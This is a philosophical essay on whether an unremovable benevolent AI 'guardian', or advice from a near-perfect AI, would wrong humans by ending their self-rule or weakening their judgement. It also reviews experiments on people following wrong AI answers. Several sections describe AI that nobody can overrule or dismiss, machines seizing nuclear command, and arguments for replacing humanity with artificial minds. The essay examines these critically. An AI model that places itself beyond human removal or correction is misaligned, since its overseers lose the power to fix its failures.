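The best-developed account of this loss comes from republicanism, a school of political philosophy unrelated to the American party. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans put political liberty first and understand it as "non-domination or independence from arbitrary power". Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the idea to Rome. A free Roman could, ideally, make a standard range of choices under the law's protection, whatever anyone else wished. A slave lacked this freedom no matter how much latitude his master gave him, because he always acted by the master's permission.

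Whether the guardian is such a master depends on what "arbitrary" means. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 143* quotes Pettit's test, which counts interference as arbitrary unless something compels it to follow the "interests and ideas" of the people it affects. Interference can therefore be arbitrary without being capricious. The newspaper applies the test to an employee whose boss favours him, and concludes that he is not free if everything depends on power the boss doesn't have to explain to anyone.

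The guardian does follow people's interests. Its defenders could add that its makers built it so that it must, whereas a kind master can stop being kind. That is a good reply about interests, but Pettit's test also covers people's ideas. If the guardian's design forced it to do whatever people collectively decided, it would only be carrying out their decisions, and humans would still rule. If not, people's ideas only give it evidence about what would be good for them, much as a dog's whimpering gives a vet evidence about where it hurts. So a guardian that nobody can overrule is a master in Pettit's sense, even if it can't help being kind. At most, the generation that designed it governed itself, and that generation also chose for all its descendants.

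Domination may not be the right complaint. Pettit is answering the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who has challenged the role republicans give freedom from domination in deciding what the law and the state should do. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny traces much of what people resent about hierarchy to being set beneath another person. On that account the guardian looks less bad, because it stands above everyone equally, so nobody has to defer to a neighbour, and it might remove many of the human hierarchies that people resent now. It isn't obvious that a machine can make someone its inferior in the relevant sense, particularly if it cannot look down on anybody.

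People might be content under the guardian, but that wouldn't necessarily make its rule acceptable. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2024) argues that designing AIs with moral status (beings whose interests matter for their own sake) to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. The argument concerns wrongs to machines, so it applies to people only by analogy. But if a servant's willingness doesn't excuse the designer who built it in, people's contentment doesn't excuse a guardian that produced it. The cases do differ, because the guardian didn't design the first people it ruled, but the difference is smaller once it has educated three generations.

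The argument also applies to the guardian. If it has moral status, and its makers fixed its kindness so that it could never stop serving people, they have built a willing servant, and both the guardian and the people it rules would have grounds for complaint.

People would also lose the chance to do good together. In *Moral Blindness*, John Harris (2016) discusses the "God Machine", an imaginary computer that stops people from carrying out gravely immoral intentions. He disputes that anything can count as moral enhancement if it denies people the choice to try to be good. The guardian leaves individuals that choice but takes it away from societies. When a parliament abolished child labour, its voters could take some credit, as they could take some blame for having tolerated it. Under the guardian there would be no child labour for them to abolish. The children would be just as well off, so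 this loss matters less than the loss of self-rule, but people who are proud of what their country has done would notice it.

### Dignity and the end of primacy

Nayef Al-Rodhan, a philosopher at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, warns in *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity* that humans may become the first species to engineer the end of their own primacy. He says the profound risk is the erosion of human dignity, which he grounds in reason, security, human rights, accountability, justice and opportunity, among other things. He fears that moral reasoning will become marginal once people treat human judgement as inferior to machine optimisation.

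The guardian could provide most of Al-Rodhan's list. It keeps people safe and might run fairer courts than any that exist now. But it can't provide accountability, because nobody can remove it or make it answer for a decision. On this point the argument from dignity is much the same as Pettit's argument from freedom. Many of the other dangers that Al-Rodhan describes, such as machines seizing energy systems or nuclear command, support only the instrumental claim.

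He also wants to link dignity to intelligence and agency, and not to biology alone, so that machines could have it too. But if dignity rises with intelligence, a superintelligence has more of it than any human, and the end of human primacy would only correct the ranking. He could avoid this conclusion by saying that everyone above a certain level of intelligence has full dignity, or that being human counts in its own right.

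### Williams's managerial aliens

In *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, after his death, the philosopher Bernard Williams argues that being human counts in its own right. He is answering the charge of speciesism, that favouring humans is a prejudice like racism. Williams holds that humans matter to humans, but not from a cosmic point of view, because he thinks there isn't one. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how rational they are. Racists who had to justify themselves made false claims about other people's intellect or morals, but "it's a human being" works as a reason without any such support.

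Williams imagines the arrival of benevolent, reasonable and moderately good-looking aliens who have been much better than humans at running peaceful societies. In their experience, such societies do need to be run, because too much "species-self-assertion" or cultural autonomy proves destructive. So they will painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Humans divide into collaborators and resisters, and the resisters organise under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams thinks this appeal makes sense, because people already rely on loyalty to their species whenever they give someone special consideration just for being human.

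Williams then challenges collaborators who accept only principles that any rational being could share. Suppose the aliens concluded from those principles that things would never improve in this part of the universe until humans were gone. The collaborators might be reluctant to agree, but they couldn't be sure that their reluctance wasn't another self-serving prejudice. Williams writes that the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

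Williams's aliens are much like the guardian, but they also take away part of human culture, which makes the resisters' case too easy. Losing a religion or customs would be a loss no matter who was in charge. If the aliens left every culture alone, the resisters would have only self-rule to defend. Williams compares the resisters to a group like the Basques, defending its identity against another group that claims to dominate or assimilate it. A small nation might get better roads and less corrupt courts by letting a larger neighbour run it, but few people would think its citizens were confused if they refused.

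But the comparison supports human self-rule rather than human primacy. A Basque patriot wants Basques to run their own affairs, but he needn't want them to come first in Spain, let alone in the world. Likewise, loyalty to humanity is a reason to resist a guardian, but not a reason to mind if machines on another planet are cleverer and richer than we are.

Christopher Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Peter Singer. Savulescu objects that species membership is arbitrary and that Williams underestimates how similar speciesism is to racism. He also objects that Williams relies on internalism about reasons, the disputed view that someone has a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about. The last objection matters most for the guardian, because if internalism is true, people's attachment to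 self-rule may be enough to make losing it bad for them. Otherwise, someone still has to show that the attachment is worth having. Williams shows that the attachment is coherent but acknowledges that group loyalty often comes with lies and violence.

*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* rests on the principle that we shouldn't discriminate against cognitively sophisticated beings purely because of what they are made of. The paper expects humans to adapt to an AI-dominated world much as aristocrats adapted to a changing one. The principle does seem to defeat the claim that humans must always come first because they are made of flesh, but it doesn't justify the guardian. When democracy replaced aristocracy, the aristocrats lost their privileges but became citizens with a vote. The guardian would rule alone with an aristocrat's privileges, over subjects who had no vote.

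### Gods and successors

For much of history, people have believed in beings far above them, and many of these people lived contentedly. Williams points out that nearly everyone influenced by humanism in the Renaissance was some sort of Christian. They ranked humans below God but thought humans important because they believed God was especially concerned with human fate. Even Martin Luther, who thought people were hideously fallen and unable to save themselves, thought it absolutely important that they were in this condition. So people can rank themselves second without thinking they are worthless. This defeats any version of the final claim on which human life must have first place to have worth.

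The contentment of religious believers is much weaker evidence that people could live well under a guardian. If there is no God, believers governed themselves or were governed by kings and bishops, whatever they thought. If there is a God, believers have an assurance no machine could give them, because they don't regard his goodness as engineering that might fail. In either case, their contentment doesn't answer Pettit, since a kind master's slave may also be content.

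Some writers would welcome machines in first place. The roboticist Hans Moravec described future robots as humanity's offspring in his book *Mind Children* (1988), and the computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued in talks that people should prepare for succession to AI instead of resisting it. Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, sets out the argument in more detail:

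1. People will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant trait that natural minds have, including consciousness, and it will be comparatively easy to leave out human vices such as cruelty.
2. People should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when it costs them comparatively little, even if this changes who comes to exist.
3. The same land, energy and materials would support much better lives for artificial creatures than for humans.
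4. So people should bring the human species to an end and devote its resources to the artificial creatures.

The second step compares failing to improve the future with harming it. Most people think it would be wrong to go on warming the planet for our own economic gain, even though the people who suffered most would owe their existence to that choice. Shiller can't find a principled difference between making the future worse and declining to make it better. He doesn't want anyone to die early. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company.

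Shiller considers the objection that imperfections give life depth, and replies that designers can include the useful ones. Another objection is that medicine might perfect human beings instead. He thinks it will probably be easier to start from scratch, and adds that humans would still need a lot of food and space. To the objection that humans make the world more diverse, he replies that artificial minds could be more varied than humans are, and that a token number of people could remain. He allows that sceptics may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

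The most doubtful assumption here is that ending humanity would do little harm to the people alive at the time. If people care deeply that humanity continues and runs its own affairs, ending it harms them, even if the last generation lives comfortably. Shiller compares this attachment to biases in favour of one's own sex or race, a charge that Williams disputes. John Danaher offers people with this attachment some comfort in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, where he argues that artificial offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die.

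Shiller's proposal also differs from the guardian in leaving the final decision to humans. He says he isn't justifying a change forced on people, and he wouldn't bar anyone from having natural children. Each generation could therefore change its mind, as long as there were still humans. Someone who thinks that machines would be worthy successors can still object to a machine that nobody can remove, just as parents may be delighted when their daughter overtakes them without wanting to give her permanent control of their bank account.

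### Could a machine matter more than a person?

A machine that ruled nobody could still threaten human primacy if its interests counted morally for more than a person's. The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that anything could have a higher moral status than a person. Nicholas Agar (2012) sets out Buchanan's view in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* before arguing against it. For Buchanan, a person is a being that can reason about what to do, hold others to account and answer to them in turn. Reasoning better than this threshold requires does not raise a person's status, so a professor of logic, for example, has no greater right to life than a plumber. Someone engineered to reason a thousand times better would be an enhanced person with the same status as everyone else.

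Agar replies that the threshold may be weak, so that moderate differences in ability don't affect status but enormous ones do. A language school can put students with quite different levels of Spanish in its intermediate class and still have an advanced class. The equality of all existing people fits a weak threshold as well as a strong one, because the differences between people may all count as moderate.

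Buchanan also holds that persons are inviolable, which seems to leave no room for a higher moral status. Agar draws on the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who thinks that inviolability comes in degrees. It may be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant if this is the only way to save a town, but it might take more than one town to justify sacrificing a superior being.

Buchanan's best point is that nobody has described what a being would need in order to qualify for the higher status. Agar answers that anyone who properly understood the requirement would already meet it, so ordinary persons shouldn't expect to understand it. He would defer to sincere beings with far better minds, just as he believes mathematicians who tell him that 0.999 recurring equals 1. But mathematicians gain nothing from that result, and other people can check the proof. A superior mind that claimed higher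 status for itself would be judging its own case. Its sincerity wouldn't be enough, because many people have sincerely believed that their race or sex outranked the others. Agar gives good reasons to think Buchanan could be wrong, but much weaker ones to think higher statuses exist.

Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, suggests three ways in which a being might come to outrank humans:

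- It might have vastly more of something that already matters, such as happiness or rationality.
- It might have a capacity that humans can't conceive of, as sea turtles can't conceive of cryptocurrency.
- It might be impossible to count. If a mind splits into a hundred copies and later merges again, it could deserve the consideration due to one person, to a hundred, or to some number in between.

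Buchanan's threshold is a natural reply to the first suggestion, and Schwitzgebel himself takes it seriously. It doesn't help with the third suggestion, because the equality of persons doesn't determine how many persons there are.

Humans could also lose out to machines of equal moral status. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020) define a "super-patient" as a being with superhuman moral status and a "super-beneficiary" as one that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than humans, feel far more intense pleasure and copy themselves as fast as hardware allowed. Buchanan's threshold does not rule this out, because a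 human could have full moral status and still have a very weak claim to more energy.

How weak humans' claim to resources would be, compared with that of digital minds, depends on the moral theory. A strict utilitarian would give energy to whoever could get the most well-being out of it. But people don't normally think a gloomy man should hand over his house to a cheerful one. Shulman and Bostrom reply that digital minds could have stronger claims to state aid and natural resources even if nobody violated anyone's rights. This seems correct, and it means that existing property rights would only partly protect humans.

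*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate individual super-beneficiaries with large populations of digital minds. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but one of their reasons for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds will greatly outnumber humans. If humans get a small share because there are a thousand digital minds for every person, humans have become a minority, but no human has lost moral standing. Being a minority might be very bad for humans, though small countries in large unions are already in a similar position.

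If a machine had higher status, humans would lose a privilege they had no right to. They might hate this, but it is hard to see how it would wrong them. It would have been easier not to create the machine. Agar thinks people shouldn't risk creating one, because nobody is obliged to create an especially needy being, and a being that is never created has no needs. Shulman and Bostrom call for planning in advance which kinds of digital minds to create. Either policy works only if humans still decide what to build.

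### Without the guarantee

The objections defeat the final claim in its broad form. Believers have had good lives without thinking that they came first, the principle about substrate leaves humans no right to come first, and loyalty to humanity doesn't require it. But the objections don't answer the narrower complaint about living under a ruler that people can neither overrule nor remove. Other goods may outweigh that complaint. Many parents would gladly accept the guardian's rule if it ended malaria, and neither Pettit's account of freedom nor Williams's account of loyalty provides a way to weigh self-rule against the lives saved.

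These objections do little to weaken the instrumental claim, because they concern cases in which second place is safe. Shiller assumes that it will be easy to leave vices out of artificial minds. Believers trust that God is good. The guardian is reliable only by stipulation, and real engineers couldn't guarantee its reliability. If they misjudged it, the fault would be permanent, because nobody could dismiss the guardian.

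Suppose, for illustration, that any ruler, human or machine, has a 1 per cent chance per decade of going badly wrong. Over 500 years, the chance of at least one failure is about 40 per cent. People who can dismiss their rulers might suffer for a decade and then start again, but under a guardian that nobody can remove, the first failure would last for ever. Such a guardian therefore has to be far more reliable than an ordinary government to be equally safe.

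Human rule is dangerous too. Humans have fought two world wars, and a third could be much worse because of the nuclear weapons they have built since. If the guardian were less likely than humans to cause a catastrophe, it could be the safer choice even though nobody could remove it. But people would need evidence of that, and they could get some by letting the machine govern for thirty years while voters kept the power to remove it. If it governed well, the only remaining reason to give up that power would be the fear that voters might one day misuse it.

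## Subjectivity, and the argument that AI would erode it

Under the benevolent guardian, the townspeople can't decide where the bridge goes, but they still have opinions about it and argue for them. If they stopped forming opinions about bridges because the guardian's were always better, they would also lose their subjectivity. A town that kept its vote could lose it in the same way. Agapova and colleagues explain this loss only as a threat to human independence, but being a subject takes three separate capacities: forming a judgement for reasons one grasps, acting on it, and answering for it.

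For example, a housing officer might have to decide which of two families gets a flat. She grasps her reasons if she can say what would have changed her mind, and can apply them to a third family in slightly different circumstances. She acts on her judgement if the family gets the flat because she chose them. She answers for the decision by explaining it to the other family, and by taking the blame and putting things right if she overlooked something.

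People can have some of these capacities without the others. A political prisoner may judge clearly but be unable to act, and a press officer may have to answer for decisions she had no part in. People can also have them to different degrees in different fields. For example, a good magistrate may be bad with money.

Subjectivity here means deciding things for oneself, which is different from consciousness and from well-being. A man whose phone picks his job, his friends and his politics is still conscious. He enjoys his dinner and grieves when his dog dies. In the Pixar film *Wall-E*, the passengers of a spaceship live comfortably but decide almost nothing, while robots carry them around on motorised chairs and keep them fed and entertained.

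Freedom of choice and formal authority are both different from judgement. A new employee may be free to pick any of forty pension funds, but if she takes the first on the list without knowing how they differ, she has hardly made a judgement. An official who signs whatever a system has drafted keeps his formal authority, although the judgement isn't his. A junior clerk who reads the same file and notices that the system has confused two people with the same name is using judgement, even though she lacks the official's authority.

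### Danaher on agents and patients

John Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2019), argues that automation will push people from moral agency towards moral patiency. A moral agent can take responsibility for what it does. A moral patient, such as a baby, can suffer harm and is owed duties, but doesn't set or pursue moral goals of its own.

Philosophers usually treat agency as a status that a being either has or lacks. Danaher accepts that robots can't take this status from people. But people can exercise their agency more or less, and he compares it to a muscle that wastes away without use. He thinks several foundations of modern societies are at risk if AI suppresses agency. One old tradition in ethics holds that a good life consists in developing traits such as courage and honesty. Liberal states justify people's rights by their capacity to run their own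 lives. And much of what counts as moral progress was a struggle to get societies to recognise the agency of slaves and women.

Danaher argues that AI will suppress agency in work, public affairs and private life. In his account, machines take most of the jobs, and a basic income supports workers but turns them into recipients. The unemployed could devote themselves to public affairs, but algorithms increasingly make the decisions there too. An official who can neither understand nor question a system's advice to refuse a welfare claim as possible fraud is "little more than a 'rubber stamp'". In private life, software already matches couples and pushes people to exercise.

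Danaher doesn't think losing one outlet for agency is a disaster. Driving gives people a chance to show concern for others on the road, but if cars drive themselves, people can show it elsewhere and may have more time for it. The crisis comes only if all the main outlets are lost at the same time. It doesn't require superintelligence or malice. The robots in *Wall-E*, for example, care about their passengers.

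His case is weakest for private life, because a dating app may choose whom someone meets, but the couple still run their own marriage. He also admits that some work frustrates agency, so automating it could be a gain. For example, a call-centre worker who has to read from a script would lose a wage but few chances to use their own judgement.

### Anders and the shame of having been born

In Danaher's account, people become passive because machines do things for them. Günther Anders (1902–1992), a German-Jewish critic of technology, suggests that people may also lose confidence in themselves. In *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956) he describes "Promethean shame", which Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026) explains as shame at having been born instead of made. People who build a machine can be proud of it, but most people encounter machines as finished goods that they can or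 can't afford, so the machines' quality reminds them of their own shortcomings.

Someone who feels this shame has a reason to defer to a machine even when they could easily judge for themselves. But the feeling is far from universal. Chess players lose to programs on their phones every day, and many enjoy using those programs to improve.

Anders's other main idea concerns people's capacity to answer for what they do. *The Obsolescence of the Human* describes a "Promethean gap", which *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* defines as a lack of synchrony between humans and their products. A passage quoted in Against the Current (2026) gives the example of the hydrogen bomb. People can make one but can't adequately imagine its consequences, and they can kill hundreds of thousands without being able to feel enough remorse. Someone who can't imagine what he has done can't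 fully answer for it, even if he signs a confession. The same might be true of an official whose system settles a million claims overnight.

### KunYuan on "subjecthood hollowing"

In a 2026 essay, KunYuan, the founder of a small AI laboratory in Singapore, describes "subjecthood hollowing" among people who keep their jobs. AI frames the problem, screens the evidence, ranks the options and drafts the reasons before a person begins to judge, and the person then approves the result. Companies call this having a human in the loop, but KunYuan says the person may only be involved at the end. He calls this formal participation, as opposed to substantive participation, in which people understand a process and really influence it.

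In one of his cases, AI finds the precedents for a judge, ranks the statutes, drafts the opinion and marks the likely grounds of appeal. The judge polishes the wording and signs, perhaps without learning which precedents the system left out. In another, a manager chooses between plans in an AI briefing. He could check the raw data, but the briefing is usually accurate and his firm rewards speed. In a third, a student asks AI to turn a vague interest into a topic, find the sources and organise the argument. She hands in a good essay without learning to do any of this herself.

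KunYuan goes too far in concluding that choosing among ready-made options isn't judging at all. A juror chooses from a few verdicts on a charge she didn't frame, after hearing evidence the court allowed and arguments the lawyers arranged, but she still has to judge whether the defendant did it. She does have an advantage over the judge KunYuan describes, because two lawyers have each tried to expose what the other left out. Ministers also depend on officials to frame problems, and sensible ministers listen to people who disagree with those officials. The danger seems to come less from letting others prepare a decision than from letting a single source do all the preparation. A second AI system could argue the other side, but this only helps people who can still tell which argument is better.

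The essay itself is a milder case. KunYuan wrote it in Chinese, and AI systems did much of the translating and refining. He directed the structure and argument himself and takes responsibility for the claims, so he kept the capacities he worries AI would erode. He accepts that AI can strengthen judgement, for example by finding blind spots and producing counterarguments.

### The Chinese debate on AI as a second subject

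Some Chinese philosophers ask whether AI will itself become a subject. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025), an article on whether AI develops continuously, Fudan University professor Yang Qingfeng rejects the idea that superintelligence would be the last in a series of ever better tools. He thinks it would be a new agent and an "Other" whom people would have to live with. He describes his article as philosophical speculation about future possibilities.

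Yang suggests that people trust today's AI conditionally, but that superintelligence might leave them only unconditional trust, like Abraham's when God told him to sacrifice his son. The comparison, which Yang takes from the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, is disturbing because Kierkegaard's Abraham can't explain to anyone what he is doing. If people trusted a superintelligence that way, they would act without understanding the reasons or being able to answer for what they did.

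Sun and Wang (2026), in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, are more concerned with where people get their values. Engineers try to align AI with human values, but Sun and Wang describe a "reverse value alignment" in which humans adjust to AI. It has three stages:

1. People trust systems they can't see into, as if the engineers had already succeeded, and some companies encourage this by presenting untested products as ethical.
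2. People adapt to the systems. They phrase their questions, and eventually their thoughts, in whatever way the software handles best.
3. Ways of thinking that resemble AI's take priority, and people neglect whatever they can't compute.

AI could erode subjectivity without any machine intending it. Sun and Wang compare this to the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel's story of a master who comes to depend on his slave until he is master only in name. If they are right, people could lose both the skill of judging and the standards they judge by.

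Their remedy is to treat humans and AI as two equal subjects, although they say this equality can exist only at the level of ideas. They would hold AI systems responsible alongside people and limit the systems' lifespan, abilities, resources and influence, for example with a function that gradually lowers a system's performance until it stops working. Such a function might reduce dependence, since people who know that their assistant will expire have a reason to stay in practice. Holding AI responsible could have the opposite effect, because officials who can blame the system have less reason to think for themselves. A second subject also doesn't have to displace the first, since people work alongside other subjects all their lives and still judge for themselves.

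### The argument step by step

Put together, these accounts suggest an argument with four premises:

1. People form their judgement, and keep it, by exercising it.
2. AI removes the need to exercise it.
3. People will take the easier path.
4. Institutions can't sustain a capacity that has withered in individuals.

If all four are true, AI will erode subjectivity first in individuals and then in whole societies.

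The first premise combines a claim about forming judgement with a claim about keeping it. KunYuan thinks an adult who has come to rely on AI too much can retrain, because he knows what he has lost. Someone who has never had to work out what the problem was, or weigh conflicting evidence, may not realise that anything is missing, so the claim about forming judgement is the more worrying one. It is less clear that judgement is a single skill. Practice at diagnosing faulty engines may not help someone tell when a friend is lying. If skills don't transfer, someone who loses judgement in one field will keep it in others, but practising in a few fields won't preserve it in the rest.

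The second premise concerns the need to exercise judgement, but people could still exercise it by choice. Cars removed most of the need to walk, yet millions of people run for pleasure, and people could likewise join debating clubs or solve problems without help. KunYuan would answer that judgement also develops through living with the consequences of one's mistakes, and being wrong in a debating club has no consequences as serious as losing a house.

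In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity* (2020), Berman Chan attacks the third premise. He thinks Danaher has shown that AI assistants will tempt people to rely on them too much, but not that most people will give in. Chan appeals to Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives its users any experience they like for the rest of their lives. Many of Nozick's readers say they wouldn't plug in, because they want to live their own lives and to be a certain kind of person. Chan expects the same reasons to lead many people to reject assistants that would run their lives.

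But Nozick's readers face one huge decision and know exactly what it involves, whereas an assistant offers to do one small task at a time, such as drafting an email. Someone who would never hand over his whole life may hand over ten thousand pieces of it, each for a sensible reason, and end up in a position he would have refused at the outset. This can happen even to people who aren't lazy. Like the wholesaler whose rival sent quotes within seconds, a student or a firm that insists on doing the thinking may fall behind those that don't. KunYuan points out that everyone who delegates gains time at once, while the loss of judgement builds up elsewhere and appears in nobody's accounts. Chan grants that people may give in despite their intentions. He is right that the burden of proof is on Danaher, and only evidence about what users do can settle how far they give in.

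The fourth premise has some support, since an appeal court can't catch a mistake in a ruling if its judges read summaries from the AI system that made the mistake. But institutions sometimes notice that they have lost a skill and bring it back. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars, years after dropping it, because ships might lose their satellite signal. It could do this because older officers still knew how to navigate that way.

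KunYuan fears a break between generations, after which nobody can ask their own questions, check evidence or take responsibility. Teachers can't pass on abilities they never acquired, and a school that deliberately makes learning slower may lose pupils to its rivals. He would revise his theory if retraining and reform repaired the damage, or if children who grow up with AI still had these abilities. He doesn't count accurate AI advice or well-run courts as evidence against it, because a society could have both even after its people had lost these abilities. This makes the theory awkward to test, since the usual signs of a healthy society are of little use, but someone could still give people a problem, take away their AI assistants and see how they do.

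### The perfect adviser

KunYuan thinks accurate advice is more dangerous than bad advice in one respect. Frequent mistakes keep people alert, but an adviser that is nearly always right gives them no reason to check its advice, so nobody is able to check it when something unprecedented happens. This objection only applies if the adviser is eventually wrong. To see whether any other objection remains, we can imagine a perfect adviser, whose recommendations are always better than a person's own judgement by that person's own standards. It recommends what she would choose if she knew all the facts and had unlimited time to think. It can't make her do anything, so it isn't a master in Pettit's sense.

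Suppose a woman asks an AI whether to move her father into a care home, and it advises her not to before the spring. She follows the advice, and things turn out well.

She has exercised her judgement in one way, since she knows the adviser has a good record and understands why that is a reason to trust it. It would be foolish to ignore an adviser like this. But if the adviser had said yes, she would have had exactly the same reason to move her father that afternoon. When he asks why he is staying at home, she can only tell him that the adviser thought it best. She can answer for trusting the adviser, but not for the decision itself, because she hasn't judged her father's situation.

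This changes if the adviser explains itself and she works through the explanation. She may see that her father would find a move in winter frightening, that a neighbour can help until April, and that she had been underestimating how much he values his garden. She has then made a judgement with help, much as a student who follows a proof understands the theorem. She can therefore exercise her judgement or surrender it when she follows the perfect adviser, depending on whether she grasps the reasons. But after a thousand good recommendations, she has no practical motive to work through the explanation.

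The phrase "by her own standards" raises a further difficulty, because people form their standards partly by making decisions. The woman makes a choice, regrets it and chooses differently next time, and so finds out how much of her own life she will give up for her father. If she had followed the adviser in everything since she was eighteen, at fifty she might still have a teenager's standards, or standards that the adviser had helped to form. In the second case, the more the adviser had shaped her standards, the less impressive it would be that its advice met them.

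A defender of the adviser can reply that it would foresee all this. If she wants to be someone who thinks for herself, then by her own standards the best advice will sometimes be to work it out alone, and a perfect adviser would tell her so. The reply is a good one. It means that the adviser would never cost her any judgement that she valued more than what she got in return. (A company that earns money whenever someone uses its assistant has much less reason to send customers away to think.)

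If people don't care about judging for themselves, either there is nothing wrong with their following the perfect adviser in everything, or subjectivity is worth having whether they want it or not. Danaher's appeal to courage and honesty supports the second view, since someone can lack a virtue without wanting it. His appeal to liberal values helps less, because a state that respects people's capacity to run their own lives also has to respect their decision to follow an adviser.

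### One field or all of them

One objection is that delegation is a choice, so calling it a loss of subjectivity may seem strange. A busy woman who tells an assistant to manage her diary has judged this a good use of the assistant, and she can take the job back if it does badly, but only while she can tell that it is doing badly. The objection also doesn't cover KunYuan's student, who never had the capacity she is supposed to have chosen to delegate.

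People also relied on doctors and maps long before AI. KunYuan replies that calculators and navigation systems only carry out a task, since their users already know what to calculate or where to go, whereas AI can define the task. This distinction is less sharp than he suggests, because search engines, which he groups with calculators and navigation systems, already determine which evidence most people see first.

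A more ambitious objection draws on *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else would recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he always has it with him, trusts it automatically, and accepted its contents when he wrote them down. By the same reasoning, an AI assistant that someone always carries and trusts might be part of her mind. Its judgements would then be hers, and she would lose nothing by relying on them.

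The comparison fails because Otto accepted the address before he wrote it down, whereas the user has never assessed the assistant's conclusions. Clark and Chalmers weren't sure that earlier acceptance was necessary, so a defender of the comparison could drop that condition. But the defender would then have to accept that a company that updated its assistant overnight was altering its customers' minds. Even if the assistant's conclusion counted as the user's own, she couldn't explain it to the people it affected. Some tools do extend judgement. For example, someone who does long division on paper gets answers she couldn't get in her head, but she carries out every step and can find her own mistakes.

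The best reply to all three objections is that delegating one field is very different from delegating all of them. An accountant who needs an operation lets his surgeon decide how to do it, but he decides whether two more years of life are worth the pain, and he can ask for a second opinion. The surgeon, in turn, trusts him with her taxes. In such a society, everyone defers to others in most fields but exercises their own judgment in a few. Each field has people who understand the reasons behind its decisions and can catch one another's errors, and everyone gets some practice at judging, which may help them decide whom to trust in other fields.

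If people handed every field to AI, the surgeon would no longer understand surgery well enough to question the system, and the accountant would no longer decide for himself whether the operation was worth it. Neither would have grounds for reclaiming any decision, so their delegation would gradually stop being a choice they could revise. Danaher has this situation in mind when he says that the crisis arises only if all the main outlets close.

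Few people will delegate everything, and neither Danaher nor KunYuan says how many fields a person can delegate before subjectivity erodes. If judgement transfers between fields, a person who still raises her own children and argues about politics may keep most of it. If it doesn't, a society would have to decide which kinds of judgement it can't do without and protect each of them. KunYuan's proposal is closer to protecting particular kinds of judgement. He would let AI assist but keep enough "friction" at the key steps for people to check them, so that students learn to frame problems and build arguments without AI, and courts don't treat AI-generated reasons as a judge's own. He concedes that anyone who does this alone will be slower than their competitors, so he doesn't expect it to come from individual self-discipline or the market.

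## Evidence on whether AI weakens human judgement

Danaher and KunYuan expect people to leave their thinking to AI because it is easier, while Chan expects many of them to resist. Following good advice is sensible, so it doesn't show whether people have stopped thinking for themselves. Several researchers have therefore given people an assistant that is wrong and counted how often they followed it.

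### Following wrong answers

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Hardly anyone writes about such details online, so the language model in the experiments nearly always answered incorrectly. Participants could leave a question blank or write "I don't know". In the first of five experiments, people without AI chose one of these options 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people who could consult the model.

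In the later experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly and people with it 9.2 per cent. Some of those with AI must have given up an answer they knew, or could have worked out, for the AI's wrong one. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people without AI averaged 29.6 out of 100 and people with it 75.9.

Paying people ten cents for a right answer and deducting ten cents for a wrong one helped a little. They consulted the AI less often and got more answers right. But even with a reminder of the stakes before every question, people with AI declined to answer only 8 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their capacity for it. This supports the premise that people take the easier path, but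 not the premise that judgement weakens without exercise.

They also argue that sensible delegation can't explain the result, because the advice was bad. This claim is too strong, since the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail, and anyone who had found AI reliable on other subjects had a fair reason to trust it about a film. A better test is whether people stop trusting an assistant that has already misled them several times.

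In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model and answered those five again. The model always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people learnt to tell whether the model was helpful or misleading, and went along with the helpful model 67 per cent of the time and the misleading one 21 per cent. When they did not reveal it, people went along with the helpful model 38 per cent of the time and the misleading one 48 per cent.

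The questions were so hard that students in a trial run averaged 47 per cent when guessing would have given them 50, so few participants had a sound judgement to fall back on. Five conversations also gave them little time to get to know the AI. But the result still qualifies KunYuan's view that frequent mistakes keep people alert, since mistakes can do so only if people find out about them. A chess player often learns within minutes that a move was bad, but a woman who asks an AI whether to leave her husband never sees how her life would have gone if she had ignored its answer.

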